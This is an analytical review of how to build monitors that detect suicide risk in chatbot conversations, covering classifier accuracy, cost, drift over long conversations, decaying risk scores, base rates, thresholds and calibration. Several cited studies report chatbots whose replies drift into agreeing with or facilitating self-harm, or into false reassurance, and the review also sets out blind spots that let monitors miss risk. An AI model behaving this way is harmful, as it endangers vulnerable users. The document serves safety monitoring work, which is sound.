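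Areias and colleagues report that the system caught 92% of risky simulated conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones. It caught only 57% of the individual risky turns, partly because it sometimes flagged risk late. Its first flag came on the same turn as the psychologists' in 55% of the risky conversations, but two or more turns later in 21%.

A verifier also can't catch anything the filter has missed. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who had explained a private shorthand for self-harm and later used it without explaining it again. Ash's classifier didn't flag the message, but the main model recognised the meaning and offered crisis resources. The classifier reads only what the user writes, not the chatbot's replies. If Ash asked "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" and the user answered "yes", the classifier would presumably not flag the answer. Leaving out the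 replies keeps the classifier independent of the main model, but it removes context that a counsellor would consider essential. In an audit of 20,000 real conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 with suicidal or self-harm content that the classifier had missed. The main model had offered help in 77 of them.

### Cost, delay and changes of policy

The main options for each stage are an embedding filter, a small fine-tuned model such as MindGuard, and a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compared several methods on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, which a psychiatrist had graded on a four-level severity scale. It also measured delay, and cost at July 2026 list prices.

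| Method | Cost per 1,000 posts | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Free | 0.22 seconds |
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.14 | 0.51 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.05 | 0.56 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning in writing first | $3.15 | 4.99 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | $3.50 | 5.56 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5 | $7.13 | 8.44 seconds |

A company that checked a million messages a day with Claude Fable 5 would pay about $7,130 a day, and each check would take more than eight seconds. If a free filter sent it only 5% of the messages, the bill would fall to about $357, and 95% of the checks would finish in a fraction of a second. This saving is a good reason to use two stages even if the verifier removes fewer false alarms than hoped. But flagged users, who may need help most urgently, would wait longest for a decision. Areias and colleagues have not yet measured how much delay and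 computing cost their reasoning step adds.

These prices are for single posts. Over 40 user messages, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every turn reads 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 messages instead of 40, not counting the chatbot's replies. Discounts for repeated text can lower the bill. Sending only the last few turns can also lower it, but the monitor then loses the earlier context.

The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) describes an AI mental-health coach whose developers run each safety check as a separate call to a language model. They accept the extra delay and cost because separate checks are easier to test and harder for a user to manipulate.

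More expensive models don't reliably classify posts more accurately. Krishnan and colleagues scored the methods by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity in one number between 0 and 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 was best at assigning posts to the four levels, with an average F1 of 0.56. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.52, the best embedding-based classifier 0.49 and OpenAI's moderation tool 0.40. Haiku's score fell to 0.44 when it had to write out its reasoning first. A majority vote among three models from different companies scored 0.54, slightly below Haiku alone.

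When the task was only to sort posts into the upper two or lower two severity levels, the free moderation tool and a classifier based on word counts both scored 0.86, and Haiku scored 0.84. A monitor that only has to separate more severe from less severe posts may therefore not need a large model, but one that has to choose between several responses probably does.

These results have serious caveats. Every post came from a forum about suicide, so the test doesn't show how well any method separates risk from everyday conversation. On another set of 405 short sentences, 180 of which didn't mention suicide, the moderation tool's score on the two-way question dropped to between 0.40 and 0.43. Written reasoning raised Haiku's accuracy on these sentences from 72% to 77%, so developers should test a verifier on the kind of text it will read. The psychiatrist who graded the posts also wrote the instructions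 for the prompted models, which gave them an advantage over the moderation tool.

A prompted model is the easiest to change. MindGuard's training labels, for example, count passive suicidal thoughts as safe if the person has strong protective factors. A company that disagreed could rewrite a sentence in a prompted model's instructions and have the new policy running the same day. To change MindGuard, it would have to rewrite the judge's instructions, relabel the 5,812 turns and retrain the classifier. An embedding filter trains faster but also needs new labels. All three would need to be tested again, which may well cost more than the retraining because clinicians would have to relabel the test conversations.

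Easy changes can also have unexpected effects. When Lyu and colleagues reworded their questions, the share of blocked replies more than doubled. They designed their guardrail to make changes more controlled. A language model answers fifteen factual questions about each exchange, and a plain text search checks whether the reply contains 988, the US crisis line, or 911. Fixed rules then turn these sixteen facts into a decision. Clinicians can change a rule without retraining anything, and developers can trace each decision to the facts behind it.

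Lyu and colleagues compared this with giving the same language model the rules and asking it directly for a verdict. The direct method sometimes failed in ways that are hard to explain. Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis number, it faulted 55 for not having one. But it raised fewer false crisis alarms overall. Of the 81 exchanges that clinicians labeled as breaking no crisis rule, it flagged 23, while the fixed rules flagged 39. Each method missed 2 of the 13 real violations. The fixed rules make errors easier to trace, but they still depend on the language model getting the facts right.

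## Detecting risk that builds up over a conversation

A monitor can score each message reasonably and still miss a crisis, because risk sometimes builds up over many messages that each look unremarkable. A user may move from complaining about school to feeling like a burden to thinking about death, without writing a single sentence that would alarm a stranger. The main model's replies may also shift from sympathy to agreement. "That sounds exhausting" is a kind reply to someone who is struggling, but twenty messages later the model may write, in the same warm tone, "I understand why you'd want it to be over".

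Scoring each message alone misses both kinds of drift. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a paper about chatbot safety in general, calls this problem "conversational risk accumulation". Each turn scores below the threshold, but the turns combine to make the conversation unsafe.

### How replies change in long conversations

Much of the evidence on drift in the main model comes from simulations. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had a language model play users with conditions such as depression or psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another model rated each reply for concerning behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings rose as conversations went on, steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis and more gradually for those with depression. In some conversations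 the replies became concerning after the first turn and stayed that way, while in others they worsened slowly or recovered.

The team also went back to the first reply that scored 7 or more, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's ratings were about 0.4 points lower than in the unchanged version. The effect was small but didn't clearly fade in that span, which is a reason to catch drift early.

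The simulated users were told to provoke failures, so these results don't show how often real users see such replies. Drift also isn't inevitable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible rating, when Anthropic models played the user and the judge. With an OpenAI model in both roles, it averaged 1.9, still the lowest of the nine models.

Replies can also become unsafe well before they encourage suicide. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested three chatbots with 50 simulated patients, for up to 20 exchanges each. They stopped each conversation when the chatbot first broke a boundary, for example by posing as a doctor, condoning self-harm or promising "you will definitely be fine". This happened after an average of 4.64 exchanges when patients adapted their pressure to the chatbot's replies, compared with 9.21 when they followed a fixed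 script of slow escalation. False certainty was the most common failure, and a monitor that looks only for encouragement of suicide would miss it. GPT-5.2 wrote the patient profiles, played the patients and judged the replies, so all of these figures depend on how it classified boundary violations.

In the chat logs of 19 people who reported harm from chatbots, Moore and colleagues looked at the replies to 69 messages in which they had confirmed suicidal or self-harm thoughts. The chatbots acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. A reply could fall into more than one category. These rates don't apply to chatbot users in general, because everyone in the study had reported harm and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model.

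Newer models do better on the same material, but unevenly. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took excerpts from 18 of these people's logs, gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, and had it write the next reply, which a language model then judged. Each column below uses a different set of excerpts, which the researchers chose because the original chatbot had shown that column's behaviour somewhere in them.

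| Model | Replies that discouraged self-harm | Replies that facilitated self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the replies that didn't discourage self-harm may have been fine, because not every message in an excerpt called for discouragement, so the effect of conversation length is more informative than the rate itself. Adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation raised the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. A related analysis found no clear effect of length on how often the model facilitated harm. A long history seems to affect how often the model discourages self-harm more than how often it openly encourages it. However, the self-harm excerpts came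 from only six people, and the added history contained another chatbot's replies, which GPT-5.4 might never have written.

Drift can also make a chatbot more distant. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues asked 43 therapists and trainees to play clients who disclosed one more risk factor for suicide in each message, such as hopelessness or a past attempt. The chatbot, an open-source model called OLMo-2-32b, nearly always expressed empathy, but by the seventh message it was only 16% as likely as at the first to invite the person to keep talking. A user who has just said something difficult could feel rejected. The study tested only one model, so other chatbots may not do the same.

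### Adding up the scores

The simplest way to detect a user's drift is to keep a running total of the monitor's scores and let old scores fade:

S_t = λS_(t−1) + x_t

Here x_t is the score of the newest message, S_t is the total after it, and λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old total that is kept. With λ = 0.8, each new message reduces the weight of all earlier messages by a fifth.

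In this invented example, a monitor scores each of ten turns by a student separately. The threshold for a single message and λ are both 0.8.

| Turn | Student's message | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can you check my chemistry homework? | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | I'm behind in everything | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 3 | I haven't slept properly all week | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 4 | My friends have stopped inviting me | 0.20 | 0.39 |
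| 5 | I don't see the point of school any more | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 6 | My family would have less to worry about without me | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 7 | I've stopped answering people | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 8 | I'm so tired of being a burden | 0.55 | 1.47 |
| 9 | It would be easier not to be here | 0.70 | 1.88 |
| 10 | Anyway, thank you for being so kind to me | 0.30 | 1.80 |

No single score reaches 0.8, so a monitor that treats each message separately never flags the student. The running total passes 0.8 at turn 6, but it needs a higher threshold because mild scores add up. If every message scores x, the total climbs towards x / (1 − λ), so a user whose messages all scored 0.17 would eventually pass 0.8 without getting worse. A threshold of 1.25 corresponds to a steady score of 0.25. The student passes it at turn 8, one message before the plainest statement. The total is still high at turn 10, when the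 student writes a thank-you that looks harmless on its own but could be a goodbye.

The drawback is that the total stays high after the danger has passed. Suppose the student feels better after turn 10 and goes back to chemistry, and each later message scores 0.05. The table shows the results for different values of λ if the threshold stays at 1.25.

| λ | Turns until a score loses half its weight | First turn above 1.25 | Later chemistry messages still above 1.25 |
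|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Never | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 7 | 37 |

With λ at 0.5, the monitor discounts earlier messages too quickly and never flags the student. Raising λ from 0.8 to 0.9 flags the student one turn earlier but adds seven flags on chemistry questions. Raising it to 0.95 adds another 29 without flagging the student any earlier. A higher threshold helps only partly. With λ at 0.95 and a threshold of 1.9, the monitor first flags the student at turn 8, as it does with λ at 0.8, but it flags 12 chemistry messages instead of one.

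Some of these later flags are useful, because someone who wrote "It would be easier not to be here" ten minutes ago may still need attention while asking about acids. But 37 banners are unnecessary, so the system could raise one flag when the total crosses the threshold and wait for the total to fall back below it before raising another. The total could also decay with time as well as with messages. Otherwise, a student who closes the app at midnight returns the next morning with the same total. Developers should choose λ using labelled conversations that include people who recovered, because using only conversations that end in crisis will always lead to a longer memory.

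When a detector adds up risk over a long stretch of conversation, the total also depends partly on the number of messages. Even if the user never has a bad hour, a small false alarm rate per message adds up over many messages. *Stateful Guardrails* comes with a benchmark of conversations of equal length, which presumably keeps a detector from scoring well just by flagging long ones.

A running total also can't detect risk that doesn't show up in the individual scores. If the monitor gives "I've stopped answering people" a score of 0.01, that message adds almost nothing to the total. And a novelist drafting a sad chapter line by line could reach the same total as the student, because the formula uses only the scores and not the messages themselves.

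### Reading the user's messages and the main model's replies

A monitor that reads the earlier messages can use their meaning. MindGuard, for example, reads each user message together with the conversation so far, so it could in principle recognise that the thank-you at turn 10 may be a goodbye. Reading the history doesn't guarantee a prompt flag, though. Sword Health's later system also reads it, and often flagged risk a turn or more after the psychologists did. Areias and colleagues found no drop in that system's accuracy in longer conversations, but their longest category started at 19 turns and contained only 47 of the 400 conversations, so the result may not hold for a conversation of several hundred messages.

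User messages contain little evidence of the problem when the main model is the one drifting. Suppose the student asks, "So you think I'm right?" and the chatbot answers, "You've carried this long enough, and I support whatever you decide." The question looks harmless, so the monitor has to read the reply to detect the problem.

In July, Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, released an early version of a monitor for chatbot replies with ROOST, a nonprofit that publishes open-source safety tools (Mila, 2026). According to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, the monitor checks for replies that encourage suicide or self-harm or give instructions for suicide. It is a fine-tuned BERT model, a type of small language model suited to sorting text into categories. It can run on an ordinary processor, so a small company could add it at very low cost. Developers can choose the balance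 between missed cases and false alarms.

The guardrail had an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 artificial examples that it hadn't seen in training. It caught about 89% of a smaller set of indirect and coded cases written by people. The second figure is probably the better guide, since a chatbot that drifts into encouragement is unlikely to use blunt language. Neither figure shows how often the guardrail would wrongly flag ordinary replies in live use, and ROOST lists testing on real chatbot output as future work.

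The guardrail also reads one reply at a time. "I support whatever you decide" is a fine reply to someone choosing between two jobs, but the sentence alone doesn't show which decision it refers to. The guardrail may catch an openly harmful reply, but it will probably miss the conversation's drift towards it. Mila plans later tools that read longer conversations and user messages.

A monitor can also combine its scores for a chatbot's replies over a conversation. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe detectors they built at Microsoft for eight chatbot behaviours that might harm users over time. These include claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human relationships and promising to agree with the user no matter what. None of the eight is specific to suicide. The detectors label the chatbot's replies and use the user's messages as little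 as possible, partly for privacy and partly because developers can change what the chatbot writes but not what the user does.

Akpinar and colleagues ran the detectors on 6,237 replies from the *DelusionEval* conversations. After the system detected a behaviour in one reply, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to detect it in the next. This clustering makes a running total more useful, because repeated detections raise it quickly while the effect of an isolated one fades. The system flagged 14.9% of these replies, compared with 1.5% in a sample of general chatbot traffic. One of the flagged replies in the general sample was a chatbot's claim that it "used to have a Roblox account". The team rightly treats a single detection as weak evidence.

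Clustering alone does not show drift. If a chatbot flattered some users constantly and others never, detections would cluster even though no conversation was getting worse. To find drift, developers would have to check whether the detection rate rises within conversations. They would also need to know which patterns come before harm to users, and the Microsoft study had no data on outcomes.

Monitors that read only the chatbot's replies can also miss what a reply leaves out. They check the text for harmful content, but in the long conversations GPT-5.4's main weakness was that it discouraged self-harm less often, and OLMo-2-32b's was that it stopped inviting people to talk. A monitor has to read both sides of the conversation to catch these omissions, because a reply such as "That sounds really hard" contains nothing to flag unless the user has just mentioned wanting to die.

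### Notes carried over from earlier conversations

Even a monitor that reads a whole conversation has no information from earlier ones when the user opens a new one. A student might describe wanting to die on Monday, then ask an ordinary-looking question about medicines in a new conversation on Thursday. Storing and rereading every conversation would be expensive and intrusive, so an obvious compromise is to keep a short note instead.

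OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes notes of this kind, called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes brief factual statements about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or danger to others. OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time", without saying how long, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note and how long it should matter. OpenAI trained the main model to respond more carefully based on these notes, but a separate monitor could read them too.

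In OpenAI's internal tests, its updates improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases by 39% when the risk was spread across conversations, and by 50% in long single conversations, where the main model has access to the earlier messages. OpenAI doesn't give the baselines, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% of cases, or from 70% to 97%. Because safe responses can't exceed 100%, the earlier rate for risk spread across conversations was at most 72%, and at least 28% of those test cases must have gone wrong before the updates. For long single conversations, at least a third must have. OpenAI designed these cases to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use was presumably much lower.

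In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests the summaries add little friction for most people, but an average over ordinary conversations would barely change even if the few users with a wrong summary were harmed.

OpenAI also reports that the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy average could come from many slightly imprecise notes or from a minority that are badly wrong. If the scale starts at 1, the average would be about the same if one note in six got the lowest score and the rest got a 5.

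A false statement in a note can do more damage than a mistaken score. If a user writes about a brother's suicide attempt and the note attributes the attempt to the user, the chatbot may treat a later question about headache tablets as a warning sign and refuse to answer it, and the user won't know why. Recording real despair as work on a story is more dangerous, because the chatbot may then dismiss the next warning as fiction. With λ at 0.8, a wrong score loses half its weight after about three messages, but a wrong note can keep its full weight until someone deletes it. Notes should therefore record what the user wrote and when, separate quotation from interpretation, and expire. OpenAI doesn't say whether users can see or correct the notes about them.

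## Setting the threshold when almost all conversations are safe

Lowering the threshold makes the monitor miss fewer people in danger but interrupt more people who are fine. The best threshold depends partly on how common such danger is, and it is very rare among users of a general-purpose chatbot.

### How common suicidal conversations are

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so this is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

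These estimates are more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its definitions and methods improved. They also come from a detector that makes mistakes. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of safe messages would put the share of suicidal messages at about 1% even if nobody was suicidal. To get 0.05%, OpenAI must have used a detector with very few false positives or corrected for them, but it doesn't say which.

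A newer estimate has the same difficulty. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. They got 0.21% when they counted only real people explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% (30,394 conversations), or 23 times as many, when they counted any conversation that touched on mental health. Suicidal conversations would be only a small part of the broader figure. The 4.90% is also doubtful because, in a check against human reviewers, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of the conversations that weren't about mental health. At that rate it would have flagged about 5% of the whole dataset even if none of it qualified, so either it made fewer mistakes on the full dataset or a large share of the 30,394 conversations are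 false positives.

Risk is far more common in chatbots built for mental health. Stamatis and colleagues had a language model read 10,000 Ash sessions from December 2025 four times each. In 224 of them (2.2%), it found possible suicidal or self-harm content on at least three readings. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a trial of the wellbeing chatbot Sona in which participants were asked whether they had recently thought that they would be better off dead or thought of hurting themselves. In the first group, 13% said they had. In the second, which included only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 20.5% did. Those figures come from a questionnaire, and people may not tell a chatbot the same things unprompted. Of the 284 alerts in the second group over the next 30 days, only 50 came from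 conversations.

The base rate depends as much on the unit being counted as on the product. In the test set that Farinhas and colleagues built for MindGuard, 3.7% of user turns were risky, but 25.4% of conversations contained at least one risky turn. Anyone who quotes a base rate, or a threshold that depends on one, should say whether it refers to messages, conversations or people.

### From base rate to precision

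With a base rate π, a sensitivity s and a false positive rate f, correct flags make up sπ of all messages and false flags f(1 − π). Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives a form of Bayes' rule:

precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

At the threshold where the larger MindGuard model caught 95% of risky turns, it wrongly flagged 5.4% of safe ones. In its own test set, where 3.7% of turns were risky, that works out as:

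(0.95 × 0.037) / (0.95 × 0.037 + 0.054 × 0.963) = 0.40

Forty percent of the monitor's flags were correct. If the same error rates held for ChatGPT, where perhaps 0.05% of messages are risky, only 0.9% of flags would be correct. Out of a million messages, the monitor would catch 475 of the 500 risky ones but also flag about 54,000 safe ones, or about 114 false flags for each true one.

A flag from this monitor multiplies the odds of risk by s/f, which is 0.95/0.054, or about 17.6. That is strong evidence, but the odds for an ordinary ChatGPT message start at 1 to 1,999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 114.

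OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its estimates: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test that was 99% accurate for both groups would flag about 100 healthy people for each sick one.

The next table keeps sensitivity at 95% and varies the false positive rate.

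| False positive rate | False flags per million messages, if 0.05% are risky | Precision if 0.05% are risky | Precision if 3.7% are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 53,973 | 0.9% | 40% |
| 1% | 9,995 | 4.5% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 32% | 97% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 49% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 83% | 99.7% |

For half the flags to be correct at the lower base rate, the monitor can wrongly flag only about one safe message in 2,100. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because catching every risky message while still wrongly flagging 5.4% of safe ones would raise precision only from 0.87% to 0.92%.

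Developers would also struggle to prove that a monitor is this specific. Even if it made no mistakes on MindGuard's 1,092 safe test turns, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.27%. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, developers would need about 6,000 safe messages with no false flags. When the rate is this low, labelling mistakes matter too. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* describes a classifier for text-based crisis counselling with a false positive rate of 7.11%. When the researchers reread its errors, they found real signs of higher risk in many of the supposed false positives.

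### Why ordinary traffic may be easier

The figure of 114 false flags for each true one is probably too high for ChatGPT. It applies MindGuard's 5.4% false alarm rate to ordinary messages, but that rate comes from conversations in which psychologists played therapy patients and talked almost entirely about distress. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula is much less likely to set off a false alarm. Verily's crisis filter, for example, raised far more false alarms on safe messages about mental health than on messages about appointments and insurance.

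Most chatbot use is unrelated to suicide. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, 1.9% of which concerned relationships and personal reflection. In a similar analysis of Claude conversations from March and April 2026, roughly 6% involved personal guidance.

Suppose that 2% of safe messages are personal and the monitor wrongly flags 5.4% of those, but only 0.01% of other safe messages. In a million messages, it would make about 1,180 false flags instead of 54,000, and its precision would be 29%. If 6% of safe messages are personal, precision falls to about 12%. These rates are invented, but they show that the overall false positive rate depends mostly on the small share of safe messages that resemble risky ones.

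The conversations that could trigger false alarms probably include more than the personal ones. Writing accounted for 28.1% of the ChatGPT conversations, and some of it must be fiction, poems and song lyrics about death. A company can only find its false positive rate by running the monitor on a sample of its own traffic. A rate measured on a mental-health test set may be far too high, and one measured on insurance questions may be far too low.

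### Eight million people and fifty messages

The same arithmetic applies if a monitor classifies users instead of messages. Suppose it reads the week's conversations of all 800 million ChatGPT users and wrongly flags 1% of the safe users, or about 8 million people. If it also catches 95% of the 1.2 million people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, only one in eight flagged users will have shown those signs. Eight million false alarms a week might be acceptable if each one only displays a helpline banner, but not if it leads to a call to a relative.

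A monitor that scores every message also has many chances to be wrong about the same user. If it wrongly flags a share f of safe messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n messages is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the monitor has a false positive rate of 1% per message, a user who writes 50 safe messages has a 39% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. That chance is 94% at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and 5% at a rate of 0.1%. To keep the chance below 1%, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one safe message in 5,000.

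Errors are rarely independent, though. The monitor may repeatedly flag a novelist writing about a suicide and never flag someone learning Spanish. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of the messages in one conversation out of ten and none in the other nine. The average rate is still 1%, but now only about 10% of 50-message conversations contain a false flag, with about five in each. Fewer people are interrupted, but those who are will find the interruptions much harder to ignore. The average rate per message doesn't show this difference, so a company should also count how many users see at least one false flag and how many see several.

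A monitor may also get several chances to catch someone in danger, because that person may write more than one risky message. If its errors are independent, a monitor that catches only 60% of risky messages has a 99% chance of catching at least one out of five. Sword Health's two-stage system caught a much larger share of risky conversations than of risky turns. A company could therefore set a stricter threshold for flagging single messages than a per-message test would suggest. This would delay some alerts and could miss people who write only one risky message.

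### When a response is worth its false alarms

A precision of 1% sounds terrible, but for some responses it is good enough. Suppose p is the probability that a particular message shows real risk. Let B be the benefit of responding to someone who is at risk, compared with doing nothing, and C the harm of responding in the same way to someone who isn't. Responding is worthwhile on average if the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

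p × B > (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives:

p > C / (B + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C, so nobody has to measure either in absolute terms. If a helpline banner does 100 times as much good for a person at risk as it does harm to someone who isn't, B = 100C and the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A call to a relative could do far more good than a banner, but a mistaken call also does far more harm. If the benefit of a correct call is only four times the harm of a mistaken one, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

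One monitor therefore needs a separate threshold for each response. A message with a 0.5% probability of risk should trigger neither response, one with 5% should trigger the banner, and one with 30% may justify the call. A single threshold of 1% would lead to many harmful calls, while one of 20% would deny the banner to many people who could have benefited from it.

The 20% threshold for the call has to rise a little if the system can choose between the banner and the call, because the call must then be better than the banner as well as better than doing nothing. Suppose a mistaken banner does 1 unit of harm and a correct one brings 100 units of benefit, while a mistaken call does 100 units of harm and a correct one brings 400 units of benefit. Switching from the banner to the call adds 300 units of benefit if the risk is real and 99 units of harm if it isn't, so the call becomes the better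 choice when the probability of real risk passes 99/399, or about 25%.

B also depends on whether the response works. If nobody reads the banner, B is zero and the threshold becomes 100%, so the system should never show it. The tenth identical banner in an evening probably has a much lower B than the first. If a response tends to make people at risk feel worse, B is negative and the system shouldn't use that response, however high the probability of risk. Developers therefore can't set the threshold until they know what the response will be and have some evidence that it helps.

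Developers can also use the rule in reverse to see what an existing threshold implies. A company that responds only when the probability is above 90% is treating a false alarm as nine times as harmful as a correct response is helpful. That could make sense when the response is sending police to someone's home, but not when it is showing a crisis banner. In practice, low thresholds for mild responses aren't universal. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the crisis banner in OpenAI's health chatbot appeared for only 4 of 14 invented patients with suicidal thoughts.

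The values of B and C are judgements, and clinicians are better placed to make them than engineers. Lyu and colleagues showed their clinicians how many extra replies the guardrail blocked because it treats unclear cases as crises, and the clinicians agreed to keep that default. They evidently considered a missed crisis much worse than an unnecessary block.

### The cost of catching the last few cases

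The decision rule applies to the message right at the threshold, which is less likely to be risky than the average flagged message. For example, lowering MindGuard's threshold to catch 95% of risky turns instead of 90% raised its false positive rate from 3.1% to 5.4%. At ChatGPT's base rate, a million messages would then produce 25 more correct flags and about 23,000 more false ones, or 920 false flags for each additional risky message caught. About 0.9% of all flags would be correct, but only 0.1% of the additional ones.

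If a missed case is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary banner (B = 100C), showing the banner for those additional flags would do more harm than good. If it is 1,000 times as bad, showing the banner would be worthwhile. These figures are rough because the step from 90% to 95% depends on about two risky turns in the test set, but the pattern is typical. A high threshold catches the easy cases, and each step down flags more messages that look like ordinary sadness.

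A developer can always make a monitor miss nothing in a test by setting the threshold just below the lowest score that any risky message received. Such a result means little without the false positive rate, because a monitor that flags everything also misses nothing. It also doesn't guarantee much about new messages. If a monitor misses none of the 42 risky turns in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 7%.

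The audit of Ash illustrates this trade-off in real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues gave clinicians only sessions that the language model had flagged but the app's own classifier had missed. They included September 2025 sessions if the model flagged them on at least one of the four readings, but December sessions only if it flagged them on at least three.

| | September: flagged at least once | December: flagged at least three times |
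|---|---|---|
| Sessions clinicians reviewed | 275 | 68 |
| Suicidal or self-harm content confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Share confirmed | 16% | 51% |

The stricter rule came with 75% fewer reviews and only ten fewer confirmed cases. The months differ in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole change. The table leaves out sessions that both detectors flagged. Those sessions were probably clearer, so the model's overall precision was likely higher than these shares. Stamatis and colleagues did not measure how often Ash's classifier wrongly flags safe sessions, and they say future studies should.

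### Turning scores into probabilities

The decision rule requires well-calibrated scores, meaning that about 20% of the messages scored at 0.2 are risky. If the true share is 2% or 60%, the company will make a different trade-off from the one it intended.

A monitor can rank messages well and still be badly calibrated. Developers often measure ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen risky message scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The larger MindGuard model had an AUROC of 0.982. Halving all its message scores would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order would stay the same, but it would ruin the calibration. AUROC can also hide differences that matter when few messages are risky. Llama Guard 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.970, yet it made about twice as many false flags as the larger MindGuard model when both caught 90% of risky turns.

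Training data is a common cause of poor calibration. About 38% of the turns that Farinhas and colleagues used to train MindGuard were risky, so its scores reflect a high base rate of risk. If the scores were accurate for that mix, a developer could correct them for a new base rate by adjusting the odds. The odds of risk are about 0.61 in the training data and about 0.0005 in ChatGPT's messages, which is roughly 1,200 times lower. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and dividing by 1,200 gives odds of 0.0075, or a probability of about 0.7%.

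| MindGuard's score | Corrected probability if 0.05% of messages are risky |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 7.5% |
| 0.999 | 45% |

After this correction, the 1% threshold for the banner corresponds to a score of about 0.92, and the 20% threshold for calling a relative to about 0.997. Both are in the top tenth of the scale. A system that rounded its scores to two decimal places couldn't apply the higher threshold properly, because 0.997 and 0.9999 would both become 1.00.

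The true probability at a score of 0.99 may be well above 7.5%, because the correction assumes that ChatGPT's safe messages are like those in MindGuard's training data and that only the proportions of safe and unsafe messages differ. MindGuard's safe training turns were about therapy topics, but most of ChatGPT's traffic isn't, so a smaller share of its safe messages should receive high scores.

Checking against live traffic is better. A developer can group messages by score, have clinicians label a sample from each group, and fit a curve that converts scores into the share of messages labeled risky. The sample should include many more high-scoring messages than a random one would, because 10,000 random messages would contain only about five risky ones. The developer then has to weight the results to match the real mix. The sample should also include some low-scoring messages, to find risky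 ones the monitor missed.

General-purpose chatbots also have calibration problems when rating risk. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a comparison with mental health professionals in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the most acute cases among veterans too low and the least acute too high. These models are old, but the same pattern would be especially a problem for a monitor with several thresholds. It would lead to too many banners and too few calls, and moving both thresholds in the same direction would fix one error but worsen the other.

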